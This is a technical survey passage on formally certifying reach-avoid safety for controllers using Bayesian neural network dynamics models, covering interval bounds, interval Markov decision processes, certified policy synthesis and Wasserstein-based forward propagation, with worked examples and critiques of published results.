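The algorithm loses more probability because it assigns each landing set the value of the worst cell it touches. In the 2023 experiments, the puck's cells are 0.02 wide in each position and 0.08 wide in each velocity. One step adds $0.35$ times the velocity to the position, so the states in one cell spread out over a width of

$$0.02 + 0.35 \times 0.08 = 0.048$$

in each position, or 2.4 cells. In each velocity they shrink slightly, to 0.93 of a cell. Depending on how it lines up with the grid, the landing set touches between 9 and 64 cells, before adding anything for noise or for disagreement between networks. A single bad cell among them is enough to reject the weight box.

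Bad cells are common near an obstacle. A landing set that touches the obstacle has a worst value of 0, so the box fails for every positive threshold. If no box passes, the cell gets a bound of 0, and landing sets that touch it at the previous step can fail in the same way. The zeros therefore spread backward into regions from which the policy actually avoids the obstacle.

A neural policy can make this worse. In a cell where the policy switches between pushing left and pushing right, the range of actions includes both and everything between them. The landing set then includes the result of not pushing sideways at all, which the policy may never do. Effects like these could explain why the bound in the 2021 paper is 0 directly behind the obstacle. Wicker and colleagues attribute that value only to the method's general conservatism.

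### Results for learned policies

This algorithm, applied to neural policies, produced the 2021 bounds of 0.444 for the puck, 0.786 for the car and 0.668 for the hovercraft. The bounds are averages over cells near the goal, only a few steps from it. Wicker and colleagues certified the puck on the open course with a horizon of 30 steps.

The 2023 paper averages over the whole state space instead, and its bounds are much lower. It tests the puck on three courses, using a policy trained in the usual way to maximize reward. The success rates come from 500 simulated runs.

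| Course | Simulated success | Average bound | Share of states with a bound above 0 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One obstacle | 0.789 | 0.212 | 0.639 |
| Three obstacles | 0.805 | 0.192 | 0.484 |
| Zigzag between five triangles | 0.815 | 0.189 | 0.193 |

No method could raise the share in the last column to 1, because the puck is certain to crash from some states, and a bound of 0 is correct for them.

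The three average bounds are nearly equal, but the courses differ in how many states have a bound and how high those bounds are. Dividing each average by the share of states with a bound gives the mean bound among those states, which is 0.33 for the course with one obstacle, 0.40 for the course with three, and 0.98 for the zigzag. On the zigzag course, the method therefore certifies less than a fifth of the states, but with bounds close to 1 on average.

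A mean of 0.98 is above 0.961, the ceiling for even a single step. Either a good part of these states are in the goal itself, where the bound is 1 by definition, or the code doesn't apply the noise factor as the paper describes. Either way, an average over all states is a poor summary. A guarantee for the puck depends on the bound for the cells where it will start.

### Deeper networks

To test the effect of depth, Wicker and colleagues trained Bayesian networks with one, two and three hidden layers of 12 units each, keeping the other settings the same. The models fitted the data about equally well, and the policies looked alike. The average bound fell from 0.811 for one layer to 0.763 for two and 0.621 for three. These figures cover only half the state space of the one-obstacle course, so they can't be compared with the 0.212 in the table.

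Interval bounds loosen at every layer, so the landing sets of a deep network are larger and more weight boxes fail. But when Wicker and colleagues drew more samples from the posterior of the three-layer network, its average bound rose to 0.867, and certification took only 1.5 times as long. At many states, the bound rose from 0 to above 0.6. The deeper network's bound had therefore been lower mostly because the search had missed safe weights.

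The three-layer network ended up above the one-layer network, which had not received the extra samples. The experiment therefore does not show how much adding layers worsens the result when each network gets as many samples as it needs. It also covers only networks with up to 36 hidden units, far smaller than those in the image classification tests.

In the 2021 paper, the search settings had a similar effect on the bound for a single step of a simulated car. More samples and wider weight boxes both raised it, because the boxes then covered more of the posterior. Wicker and colleagues warn, however, that overly wide boxes make the landing sets too loose.

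If the noise factor applies as described, the ceiling for ten steps is 0.669, so at most about 40% of the states in the 0.867 average can be ten or more steps from the goal. A horizon of 50 steps gives the system plenty of time to reach the goal, but it doesn't mean that the method can certify trajectories that need 50 steps.

### The number of cells

Splitting each of $n$ coordinates into $m$ intervals gives $m^n$ cells, and the algorithm must process nearly all of them at each of $N$ steps. The amount of computation therefore grows linearly with the horizon $N$ and exponentially with the number of coordinates $n$.

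For the puck, Wicker and colleagues used 35 intervals for each position and only 5 for each velocity, which makes

$$35 \times 35 \times 5 \times 5 = 30{,}625$$

cells. Splitting the velocities as finely as the positions would have given 1.5 million. Certifying 50 steps took six hours on 90 processor cores. If the certification used this same grid, that is about 1.3 seconds of one core's time for each cell and step. The cells within one step are independent of each other, so the work divides easily among many processors.

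Letting the puck move in three dimensions would add one position coordinate and one velocity coordinate, which would multiply the number of cells by 175. At the same time per cell, the six-hour computation would take about 44 days. A better verifier for each cell would raise the bounds, but the number of cells would grow just as fast. Wicker and colleagues say in the 2021 paper that a formal reach-avoid certificate has to account for how all the coordinates may depend on each other, which is why methods that handle thousands of pixels in a single prediction don't help here.

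Dividing only the coordinates that matter for safety reduces the number of cells. The 2021 paper does this for a simulated ball robot with eight state coordinates. For a guarantee over several steps, each cell must then include every value the remaining coordinates can take, which makes the landing sets larger.

Both papers also report results with many more dimensions, but only for a single step. The introduction of the 2021 paper mentions a 25-dimensional car, with 23 state coordinates and two actions. The certificate guarantees that the next action will not move the car away from the goal. This needs no grid over the whole state space, because there are no steps to chain together.

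The 2023 paper extends the puck example to 16 spatial dimensions and still finds a bound of about 0.5. It describes this as 48 dimensions because it counts 16 positions, 16 velocities and 16 force components, which are the actions. The horizon is again one step, towards an intermediate goal that moves with the puck. With 32 noisy state coordinates, the noise factor alone limits the one-step bound to $0.99^{32} = 0.725$. Even if someone could chain such certificates, five steps at 0.5 each would give a guarantee of only 0.03.

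### Interval Markov decision processes

A related approach replaces the whole system with a finite model called an interval Markov decision process. In an ordinary Markov decision process, there is a finite set of states, and each action gives a probability for every possible next state. In the interval version, these probabilities are known only to lie between a lower and an upper limit. Each cell becomes one state of the model, and one more state represents everything outside the safe region. The limits must be wide enough to hold for every point in the cell.

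Adams, Lahijanian and Laurenti (2022) build such a model for an ordinary neural network with Gaussian noise in *Formal Control Synthesis for Stochastic Neural Network Dynamic Models*. They use linear bounds on the network to enclose all its predictions from a cell. The noise spreads each prediction over the neighbouring cells, and they compute the probability of landing in each cell directly from the Gaussian formula.

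For example, suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the target cell is $[0,1]$, and the predictions from the starting cell lie between 0.8 and 1.6. The probability of landing in the target is largest when the prediction is closest to the middle of the target, at 0.8, and smallest when it is farthest away, at 1.6, so the upper and lower bounds are 0.367 and 0.219. In several dimensions, the same rule applies to each coordinate after a change of coordinates that makes the noise independent.

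The calculation of a lower bound on success also runs backward from the goal. At each cell, it uses the probabilities within the limits that make success least likely.

| Successor | Value | Lower limit | Upper limit | Worst case |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Good cell | 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Middling cell | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Unsafe region | 0 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Giving every successor its lower limit uses up 0.75 of the probability. The remaining 0.25 goes to the worst successor until it reaches its upper limit, and then to the next worst. The guaranteed value is $0.60 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.5 = 0.665$. With a single high threshold, only the good cell would count, and the value would be 0.54.

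This approach doesn't cut off the noise, so it has no factor $\eta^n$. It also gives an upper bound, 0.795 in the example, by assigning the spare probability to the best successors first. A wide gap between the two bounds means that the cells are too coarse. From the lower bound alone, an engineer can't tell whether the state is dangerous or the bound is loose.

Adams and colleagues use this gap to decide which cells to divide further. They split cells that have both a wide gap and uncertain incoming transitions, along the direction in which the network stretches them most. For a car overtaking an obstacle, with three state coordinates, the final grid had about 10,000 cells, a fifth as many as a uniform grid of the same fineness would need. Most of the small cells lay in critical places such as the corners of the obstacle. The calculation took 36 minutes.

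Their largest example has five state coordinates and networks with five hidden layers of 100 units. It needed about 15,000 cells and took two hours on a laptop processor, including the search for a good policy. The puck experiments had fewer coordinates and much smaller networks, and used far more hardware. But 15,000 cells in five dimensions are only about seven per coordinate, so the adaptive grid delays the exponential growth without removing it. The model also needs limits for every pair of cells, which here means more than 200 million pairs for each action.

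The networks in this work have fixed, known weights, so the certificate accounts for noise but not uncertainty about the model. In principle, the method extends to a posterior made of 500 sampled networks. The engineer can average the limits across the networks, which gives valid limits for the posterior predictive distribution and so a guarantee for weights redrawn at every step. Alternatively, the engineer can analyse each network separately under the given policy and average the 500 final bounds, which gives a guarantee for weights drawn once and kept for the whole trajectory. Either way, building the limits takes 500 times as much work.

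### Intervals for a Gaussian process, and intervals from data

The limits can also include uncertainty about the model. In *Safety Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Gaussian Process Regression*, Jackson, Laurenti and colleagues (2020) study a deterministic system whose equations are unknown. They train a Gaussian process on noisy observations and use a theorem that bounds the distance between its mean prediction and the true dynamics. For each coordinate, the bound holds at all points simultaneously with probability at least $1-\delta$.

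Suppose the error is at most $\epsilon$. If the mean prediction lies inside the target and more than $\epsilon$ from its edge, the true next state is also in the target. If the mean prediction lies more than $\epsilon$ outside, the true next state is not in the target. In between, either could happen, so the lower and upper limits on the probability are 0 and 1. So for $n$ coordinates, the lower limit on the probability of reaching a target is either $(1-\delta)^n$ or 0.

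The guarantee therefore applies to the real system, whereas the bound $K_k$ applies only to the learned model. The guarantee requires the true dynamics to belong to a class of functions with a known bound on their complexity, which in practice the engineer has to supply.

Jackson and colleagues tested the method on systems with two coordinates, using 1,000 observations and a grid of 1,024 cells. They proved that a system that can switch between two linear rules at every step stays safe for 1,000 steps when it starts in certain cells, however it switches. For a nonlinear system that spirals slowly outward, they could guarantee safety after six steps only near the centre. A small $\epsilon$ narrows the middle zone but increases $\delta$, and when they reduced $\epsilon$ too far, the guaranteed probability dropped to 0 almost everywhere.

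The recursion allows for a possible new model error at every step. For an unchanging system, the result is valid but looser than necessary, because the error bound either holds everywhere or doesn't. Choosing worst-case probabilities at each step is conservative in the same way. *Data-Driven Abstraction and Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (2025) explicitly allows a different probability within the limits every time the system returns to the same state and action. If the limits contain the true probabilities, the result also holds for a system that never changes. Limits for a posterior average don't give this guarantee, because the probabilities under the one correct network may lie far outside them.

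The method in the same 2025 paper learns the limits directly from a dataset, without a Bayesian neural network. The policy is guaranteed to succeed with probability at least $\rho$, and the chance of collecting a dataset for which this is false is at most $\beta$.

*Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) compares learning the limits from samples with deriving them from a Lipschitz constant, which bounds how much the next state can change for a given change in the present state. Using the Lipschitz constant can enlarge the landing sets so much that the model includes transitions that never occur in the data. Learning from samples can determine, given enough trajectories, whether each transition's probability is exactly zero or clearly above zero.

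Learning from data alone runs into the number of coordinates as well. Zhang and Soudjani (2025), in *Non-parametric Formal Synthesis of Unknown Stochastic Systems*, estimate the transition probabilities without assuming any particular form for the dynamics or the noise. They prove that the error shrinks in proportion to

$$n^{-1/(3+d)},$$

where $n$ is now the number of observations and $d$ the number of state coordinates. To halve the error, an engineer needs 32 times as much data with two coordinates, 128 times as much with four, and 32,768 times as much with twelve. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) still names scaling to large models as a central difficulty of finite abstractions, and turns to certificates that a neural network learns and a verifier then checks.

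## Choosing a controller that can be certified

On the course with one obstacle, the learned policy brought the puck to the goal in 79% of simulated runs, but its average proven bound was only 0.212. To raise the bound, an engineer can put more computation into the proof, with more weight samples or smaller cells, or change the policy, since some policies are easier to prove safe than others. A policy that cuts close to a corner may nearly always succeed, but it can't be certified as safe if its landing sets touch the obstacle. Swinging wider leaves space for the landing sets to miss the obstacle even when the bounds are loose.

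The reward gave the learned policy little incentive to keep that margin. It was the distance moved towards the goal, minus a penalty that grew smoothly near obstacles, so the policy could trade some risk of collision for faster progress.

### The maximally certified policy

In their 2023 paper, Wicker and colleagues call a policy maximally certified if no other policy has a higher lower bound $K_0(q)$ for any cell $q$. They look for it with the same backward recursion as before, except that the algorithm now also chooses the action. For a safe cell,

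$$K_k^*(q) = \max_u \; \eta^n \sum_i v_{i-1} \Pr[\,w \in H_i(u)\,].$$

Here $H_i(u)$ contains the weights that send the whole cell, under action $u$, into cells whose value at the next step lies between $v_{i-1}$ and $v_i$. The algorithm stores the best action along with its bound, so it ends with a table of actions, one for each cell and time step.

Three invented actions for a cell near a corner show what the maximum rewards. The noise factor is the puck's 0.961.

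| Action | Mass of the accepted weights | Value of the cells they reach | Bound |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cut past the corner | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.346 |
| Swing wide | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.776 |
| Brake | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.666 |

Cutting the corner leads to the best cells, but for most networks the landing set touches the obstacle. Swinging wide gets the highest bound.

The algorithm does not need to compare whole sequences of actions, because $K_{k+1}^*$ already accounts for good choices at later steps. With 100 actions and 50 steps, it runs 5,000 tests per cell instead of comparing $100^{50}$ possible sequences.

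The search may miss the best policy, since the maximisation is not convex and the algorithm tries only some of the actions. The guarantee still holds because the bound is valid for every policy, so whichever policy the search returns, its true reach-avoid probability under the model is at least its own bound. A poor search only gives the engineer a lower bound than a better search would.

A policy with a higher bound can still be less safe. If one policy succeeds with probability 0.95 and has a bound of 0.2, and another succeeds with probability 0.85 and has a bound of 0.8, the search picks the second. That is the right choice for someone who needs a guarantee, but both are worth simulating.

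### Two corrections to the printed theorem

The synthesis theorem in both papers multiplies each probability by $v_i$, the upper end of the band, whereas the certification theorem uses the lower end, $v_{i-1}$. Only the lower end is sound. In the earlier chain of two cells, 90% of the mass sends cell A into a cell worth 0.941, and the correct bound is 0.838. Now take the bands $[0, 0.941]$ and $[0.941, 1]$ and use their upper ends. The 90% counts as if it led to certain success. If the other 10% leads straight into an obstacle, it counts as 0.941, and the "bound" comes to

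$$0.99 \times (0.90 \times 1 + 0.10 \times 0.941) = 0.984.$$

The certification algorithm itself multiplies by the lower end, so certifying the finished policy with it avoids the mistake.

The claim that the backward pass finds the best policy also needs a small correction. It holds only if raising one cell's value never lowers another's, but with the bands as printed, it sometimes does. For example, suppose a landing set touches two cells worth 0.45 and 0.48, both in the band from 0.4 to 0.5. If a better action raises the second cell to 0.55, the landing set straddles two bands and is counted in neither. Sorting the weights by the lowest-valued cell they can reach fixes this. Even then, the result is the best only among policies that use a single action throughout each cell.

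### Testing a grid of actions

The first procedure divides the range of actions into a grid and tries the midpoint of each part. For the puck, Wicker and colleagues used 100 force vectors. The algorithm does the following for each cell, time step and action:

1. Draw 250 weight vectors from the posterior.
2. For each one, compute the landing set of the cell under this action, including the noise margin.
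3. Find the lowest value of $K_{k+1}^*$ that the landing set touches.
4. Average these 250 values to get the action's score.

The action with the highest score goes into the table. Each score is an estimate, and the highest of 100 estimates tends to be too high. If all the actions had a true score of 0.8, the highest estimate could be about 0.06 too high by chance. The scores are therefore suitable for ranking actions, but the bound has to come from certifying the chosen action separately.

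In cells where every action scores 0, the printed algorithm returns its starting value, a force of zero, and the puck coasts. An engineer can use the learned policy in those cells instead. This doesn't affect any bound, because the proof already counts these cells as 0.

Certification requires $N m^n$ cell tests, and synthesis multiplies that number by $t^c$ when each of the $c$ action components can take $t$ values. On the puck's grid of 30,625 cells, 50 steps require about 38 billion landing sets. Synthesis took 8 hours on 90 processor cores, compared with 6 hours for certifying a given policy. The difference is surprisingly small for a hundred times as many actions, and the paper doesn't explain it. With ten values per force component, letting the puck move in three dimensions would multiply the number of actions by ten and the number of cells by 175.

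### Training one neural policy per time step

The second procedure replaces the table with neural networks, one for each time step, trained from the last step to the first. Each network starts from the weights of the one trained just before it. Let $A_k$ be the set of states with $K_{k+1}$ at or above a threshold $p_t$, and $R_k$ the set of states with $K_{k+1}$ at or below $1 - p_t$. For a state $x$, let $\bar f(x)$ be the average next state that a sample of networks from the posterior predicts under the policy. Training minimises

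$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \alpha\, d\big(\bar f(x), A_k\big) - (1-\alpha)\, d\big(\bar f(x), R_k\big),$$

where $d$ is the distance from a point to a set. The first term pulls the prediction towards well-certified states, and the second pushes it away from poorly certified ones. Wicker and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.25, which gives the push three times the weight of the pull.

The paper prints both signs reversed, so minimising its formula as written would drive the puck towards the bad states. The formula also sums the predictions where it should average them. Even the average can mislead when the networks fall into two groups, as in the earlier example of the two speeds. Averaging the distances instead of the predictions avoids this.

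To make the policy robust, training minimises an upper bound on the worst loss in a small neighbourhood of $x$. Interval bound propagation computes this bound, which is differentiable, so gradient descent can reduce it. Weight boxes pass or fail as a whole, so a small change in the policy often leaves the certificate unchanged and doesn't show how to improve the policy. The distances also help training because they shrink gradually, even while every box still fails.

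The training cost doesn't grow exponentially with the number of action components. But $A_k$ and $R_k$ come from the values of the cells, so a guarantee over several steps still needs the full grid of states. The 2023 paper shows this kind of synthesis only for a single step. In a version of the puck with four spatial dimensions (eight state coordinates and four force components), synthesis improved the bound considerably. A grid of actions with ten values per force component would need 10,000 actions.

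### Learned and synthesized policies compared

Wicker and colleagues compared the learned policy with one from the grid procedure on the puck's three courses. Both policies are tables of actions and are paired with the same Bayesian model. The last column is the average bound divided by the share of states with a bound above 0.

| Course | Policy | Simulated success | Average bound | Share with a bound above 0 | Average among those states |
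|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One obstacle (V1) | Learned | 0.789 | 0.212 | 0.639 | 0.33 |
| | Synthesized | 0.94 | 0.789 | 0.808 | 0.98 |
| Three obstacles (V2) | Learned | 0.805 | 0.192 | 0.484 | 0.40 |
| | Synthesized | 0.94 | 0.597 | 0.624 | 0.96 |
| Zigzag | Learned | 0.815 | 0.189 | 0.193 | 0.98 |
| | Synthesized | 1.00 | 0.710 | 0.910 | 0.78 |

The average bound rose by a factor of 3.1 to 3.8. These results do not support the claim in the paper's introduction that certified probabilities are eight to nine times higher. Simulated success also rose, probably because the synthesis gives no credit for a trajectory that touches an obstacle.

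The paper calls the share of states with a bound above 0 the certification coverage, so a state with a bound of 0.01 counts as much as one with 0.99. On the zigzag course, coverage rose from 19% to 91%, but the average bound among covered states fell because many of the newly covered states have smaller bounds. The table doesn't show how many states reach a particular level that an engineer might need, such as 0.9. The averages imply that at least 62% of all states reach 0.9 under the synthesized policy on the one-obstacle course, but on the zigzag course it's possible that none do.

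These results also give more reason to doubt that the code applies the noise factor, which would cap every bound outside the goal at 0.961. The covered states on the one-obstacle course average 0.98. With the cap, that average would require about 40% of them to lie in the goal, even if all the others were a single step away. That seems very unlikely, so the published bounds are probably too high for the paper's noisy model. The comparison between the policies is less affected, assuming both went through the same code.

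The 2021 paper helps separate gains in safety from gains in provability. It trained neural policies by gradient descent on the reward and the bound together, and tested them from states near the goal. The average bound rose from 0.668 to 0.971 for the hovercraft and from 0.786 to 0.855 for the car. All 100 simulated runs had already succeeded with the original policies, so most of the gain must come from behaviour that is easier to certify. For the puck on the open course, the bound rose from 0.444 to 0.960 and simulated success from 0.738 to 0.986. The original policy had pushed too weakly in one direction, and the synthesis corrected this.

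### When the model is confidently wrong

All these bounds hold for the learned model, and choosing actions by their bound makes errors in that model more dangerous. Suppose that in some cell each of the 100 actions really succeeds with probability 0.8, but the model wrongly gives three of them 0.99. A policy that chose at random would pick one of those three 3% of the time. The synthesis always picks one of them, and certifies a success probability that the real system does not reach.

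The posterior protects against some of these errors. When the sampled networks predict different outcomes for an action, their landing sets scatter and the score drops, so the policy tends to avoid actions with uncertain outcomes. *Beyond Conservatism* (2026) describes two reinforcement learning methods designed to avoid uncertainty in a similar way. MOReL discourages policies from entering uncertain regions, and MOPO penalises uncertainty during policy optimisation. None of this helps when the networks make the same wrong prediction, which may happen if approximate inference has made the posterior too narrow.

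A more accurate model reduces the problem but rarely removes it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if it ranks one policy above another while the real system ranks them the other way round. The paper proves, for finite sets of states and actions, that such a pair exists in any sufficiently rich set of policies unless the model orders all of them exactly as reality does. (The exception is when the model or reality rates all the policies equally.)

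Many of these reversals are too small to matter. For rewards between 0 and 1 at each step, the paper shows that no reversal can exceed $\varepsilon$ as long as the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps that count before discounting makes rewards negligible, is at most

$$H = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

Here $\delta$ is the largest error in the model's one-step probabilities, measured over all sets of next states. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.001$, $H$ is 10.6 steps. For $H$ to reach 50 steps, $\delta$ must fall to about 0.00004. The puck has continuous states and a different objective, so these numbers do not apply to it, but they show how quickly the model's error must shrink as the horizon grows.

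Retraining addresses the problem by testing the model where the policy relies on it. The puck's model came from rounds of data collection that worked this way, each followed by a new model and an updated policy. If the policy exploits an error, its runs produce data that contradict the model, and the next posterior should shift toward those data. This corrects the errors that matter for the current policy, although the updated policy may exploit new ones.

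In the synthesis experiments, Wicker and colleagues changed the policy but did not retrain the Bayesian model, so the model had learned mostly from places that the old policy visited. An engineer should run the synthesized policy, refit the model on the new data, and repeat the synthesis and certification, since the old certificate holds only for the old posterior.

Collecting that data can be dangerous, because the engineer has to run a policy before trusting it. *Beyond Conservatism* keeps the deployed policy cautious and decides separately which new interactions would improve the model. Another precaution is to use the model only where its epistemic uncertainty is below a threshold, as *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (2026) does. In the backward pass, an engineer can get the same effect by removing the uncertain cells from $S$. The bounds stay valid for the original task,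 because avoiding more states only makes the task harder.

### Putting the certificate into the training loss

Recent work on controllers for other kinds of models also makes the proof part of training. The simplest approach is to penalise loose bounds. *BernBRS* (2026) adds a penalty to an ordinary reinforcement learning loss, based on the width of the range of actions the policy can take in a small box around each observation. This penalty would help in the cells where a neural policy switches from left to right.

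*Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* penalises the size of the reachable sets over several steps when training both the dynamics model and the controller. This could make the dynamics model less accurate, as training with interval bounds could. In a quadrotor example from *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a model trained with the verifier's bounds was five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples.

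*Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets* (2025) uses an approach similar to training policies one step at a time. It first computes sets of states from which the system can safely reach the goal, then uses them to guide the training of a neural controller. However, its final guarantee is statistical.

Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026) link training to proof most closely, in *Training with Hard Constraints*. They observe that deep policies often fail certification, and that engineers then retrain them without knowing what to change. Their method trains the controller together with a second network, the certificate, which must satisfy a set of inequalities everywhere in the state space. It divides the space into cells, bounds the worst violation of each inequality in each cell, and uses the total as the loss. A loss of zero proves that the reach-avoid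 probability is at least the chosen target.

Kong and colleagues reached a target of 0.95 on four systems with two or three state coordinates. Training took about five minutes for a pendulum and 23 hours for a model of a tilt-rotor aircraft, which needed 167,411 cells. If the loss stays above zero, the method gives no guarantee for that target, whereas the backward pass gives a valid bound for any policy it produces. Kong and colleagues suggest starting with a low target and raising it in stages, so that an earlier guarantee still holds if a later attempt fails.

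*Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems* (2026) represents the certificate by polynomials that may change from step to step, and finds it together with the controller by convex optimisation. It avoids neural networks for the certificate because they remain difficult to verify. The method assumes that the system's equations and the size of its noise are known.

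## Propagating the state distribution forward

The backward calculation must assign a value to every cell, including cells the puck would almost never visit. An engineer can instead start from the initial state and carry its distribution forward from $x_0$ to $x_1$, then to $x_2$, and so on. This concentrates the computation where the system is likely to be. But these distributions have no formula, so every forward method replaces them with simpler ones, and only some methods bound the resulting error.

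### Moment matching and particles

Moment matching, the Gaussian approximation described earlier, keeps only the mean and variance of each state. Agathe Girard and colleagues used it in 2003 to predict several steps ahead with Gaussian processes. When the current state is Gaussian, the prediction generally is not, but its mean and variance have exact formulas for a common type of Gaussian process.

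In 2011 Marc Deisenroth and Carl Rasmussen built a learning method called PILCO on this idea. It predicts a trajectory as a sequence of Gaussians, computes the expected cost, and uses the gradient of that cost to improve the policy. Yarin Gal and colleagues replaced the Gaussian process with a Bayesian neural network in 2016. Such a network has no formulas for the mean and variance of its prediction, so they ran particles through networks drawn from an approximate posterior, fitted a Gaussian to the outputs, and drew new particles from it for the next step. Drawing new particles breaks the link between a state and the network that led to it, which can make the computed variance too small if the weights are fixed.

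Moment matching also merges separate peaks into one. Suppose an obstacle covers sideways positions from −0.2 to 0.2, and the puck is equally likely to pass it on the left, around −0.3, or on the right, around 0.3, with a standard deviation of 0.03 in each case. The true probability of a collision is about 0.0004. The matching Gaussian has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.30, which gives a collision probability of 0.49.

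The Gaussian approximation can also severely underestimate the risk of failure. Suppose 99% of the probability mass lies near 0 and 1% near 1, each with a standard deviation of 0.01, and states above 0.9 are unsafe. The probability of failure is 1%. The moment-matched Gaussian has mean 0.01 and standard deviation 0.1, which gives a probability of failure below $10^{-18}$. Such errors are tolerable in PILCO, because it needs a cost that it can average and differentiate, but not in a safety certificate.

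Particles keep the distribution's separate peaks unless the method fits a Gaussian to the particles, but they easily miss rare events. With 500 particles and a failure probability of 0.1%, there is a 61% chance that no particle fails. Adams, Patanè and colleagues (2024) note in *Finite Neural Networks as Mixtures of Gaussian Processes* that statistical guarantees for such samples rely on assumptions such as bounded support or low dimension. The outputs of a network with random weights typically violate these assumptions.

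### Carrying a ball of distributions forward

To prove something about an approximate distribution, we need to measure how far it is from the true one. Think of each distribution as a pile of sand with total mass 1. The Wasserstein distance is the least effort it takes to reshape one pile into the other, where effort is the amount of sand times the distance it moves. Formally, for $\rho \ge 1$,

$$W_\rho(P,Q) = \Big(\inf\, \mathbb{E}\,\|x-x'\|^\rho\Big)^{1/\rho},$$

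where the infimum runs over all ways of pairing states $x$ drawn from $P$ with states $x'$ drawn from $Q$. Moving 1% of the mass by a distance of 1 gives $W_1 = 0.01$ and $W_2 = 0.1$, so a larger $\rho$ puts more weight on long moves. The means of two distributions can never be further apart than their Wasserstein distance.

Adams, Figueiredo and Laurenti (2025), in *Formal Uncertainty Propagation for Stochastic Dynamical Systems with Additive Noise*, use this distance for systems of the form $x_{k+1} = f(x_k) + v_k$. The function $f$ describes the closed loop, including the policy. They allow the initial distribution and the noise distribution to be uncertain, as long as each lies within a given distance of a known mixture of Gaussians. All distributions within that distance form a ball, and the method computes a new ball at each step:

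1. Replace the centre of the ball, which is the approximate distribution of $x_k$, with a finite set of points. Each point carries the probability of the region closest to it.
2. Run each point through $f$.
3. If there are too many points, merge them into clusters.
4. Add the noise, which turns each point into a Gaussian and the whole set into a mixture of Gaussians.
5. Compute a radius large enough for the new ball to contain every possible distribution of $x_{k+1}$.

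To see how the radius grows, let $e_k$ be the distance between the true and the approximate distribution of $x_k$. Pair the true states with approximate ones so that the pairs are as close as $e_k$ allows. Suppose $f$ never increases the distance between two states by more than a factor $L$. After one step, the members of each pair are at most $L$ times as far apart, and adding the same noise to both doesn't change their distance. If the points, the clusters and the uncertainty about the noise together add at most $d$, then

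$$e_{k+1} \le L\,e_k + d, \qquad e_N \le L^N e_0 + d\,(1 + L + \dots + L^{N-1}).$$

With $e_0 = 0$ and $d = 0.01$, the bound depends heavily on $L$:

| Steps | $L = 0.9$ | $L = 1$ | $L = 1.1$ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 0.065 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| 20 | 0.088 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| 50 | 0.099 | 0.50 | 11.6 |

For $L < 1$ the error settles at $d/(1-L)$, which is 0.1 in the first column, so the bound stays useful over an unlimited horizon. For $L > 1$ the error grows exponentially.

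The puck example shows how loose a bound based on a single factor can be. For a given sequence of forces, one step can increase the distance between two states by a factor of up to 1.16, because a difference in velocity becomes a difference in position. Over 50 steps, the recursion multiplies an initial error by $1.16^{50}$, or about 1,600 with the unrounded factor. The true dynamics increase it at most fivefold, since friction slows the puck and no difference keeps growing at the maximum rate. The recursion applies the maximum factor at every step, much as repeatedly drawing a box around a rotating set adds new corners each time.

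Adams and colleagues use a more refined formula than a single global $L$. For each point $c$, it bounds $\|f(x)-f(c)\|^\rho$ by a multiple of $\|x-c\|^\rho$ plus a constant, which can account for a jump in $f$ near that point. This matters for a policy that switches between left and right, because no finite $L$ holds across a jump.

Tests of the method ran for 20 steps with $\rho = 2$. For a system that spirals inward and shrinks distances by a factor of 0.8 per step, the radius settled at about 0.1. For a neural network model of a pendulum, with two hidden layers of 64 units, the radius after 20 steps was between 0.355 and 0.554, depending on the number of points and clusters. For a system of four connected water tanks, with four state coordinates, it was between 0.325 and 0.524. Using 1,000 points instead of 100 reduced these radii only slightly, so a few well-placed points give most of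 the benefit. The backward calculation for the puck, which also has four coordinates, needed 30,625 cells.

For the pendulum, raising the uncertainty about the noise distribution by 0.09 raised the final radius by 1.88, or 20.9 times as much. A ratio of exactly 20 would mean $L = 1$, so the uncertainty accumulated almost linearly, although the paper describes the accumulation as exponential. With both the initial and the noise uncertainty set to 0.001, the final radius was still 0.423. Only about 0.02 of that comes from these uncertainties, and the rest comes from the method's own approximations.

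A forward calculation starts from one distribution, whereas the backward calculation covers every starting state at once. Starting from a ball of distributions partly makes up for this. If the ball is centred on the state $x_0$ with radius 0.1, then for every state within 0.1 of $x_0$ it contains the distribution in which the system certainly starts there, so the result holds for all of these starting states.

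### From a distance to a probability of failure

A small Wasserstein distance does not mean that two distributions give every set a similar probability. Moving all the mass by 0.001 costs almost nothing, but it can carry the mass across the edge of an obstacle. To get a safety bound from the distance, we enlarge the unsafe set $U$ by a margin $r$ and call the result $U^r$. If $P$ is the true distribution and $Q$ the approximate one, then

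$$P(U) \le Q(U^r) + \frac{W_1}{r}.$$

To prove this, we again pair the true and approximate states. If a true state lies in $U$, its partner either lies in $U^r$ or is more than $r$ away. The first event has probability at most $Q(U^r)$. By Markov's inequality, the second has probability at most $W_1/r$, since the average distance between partners is $W_1$. The same argument with $W_2$ gives $(W_2/r)^2$ in place of $W_1/r$.

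Suppose the approximate distribution is a standard normal, states above 3 are unsafe, and $W_1 = 0.01$. A margin of 0.1 bounds the probability of an unsafe state by $0.002 + 0.1 = 0.102$. A margin of 0.65 gives $0.009 + 0.015 = 0.025$, which is about the lowest bound that any margin gives. If $W_2$ is also 0.01, a margin of 0.25 lowers the bound to 0.0046. The probability of a state above 3 under the standard normal itself is 0.0013.

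For larger distances, the required margin quickly becomes impractical. Even the smallest pendulum radius, 0.355, requires a margin of 1.6 to reduce the last term to 5%. For the distance of 11.6 listed in the table, any margin below 11.6 gives a bound above 1.

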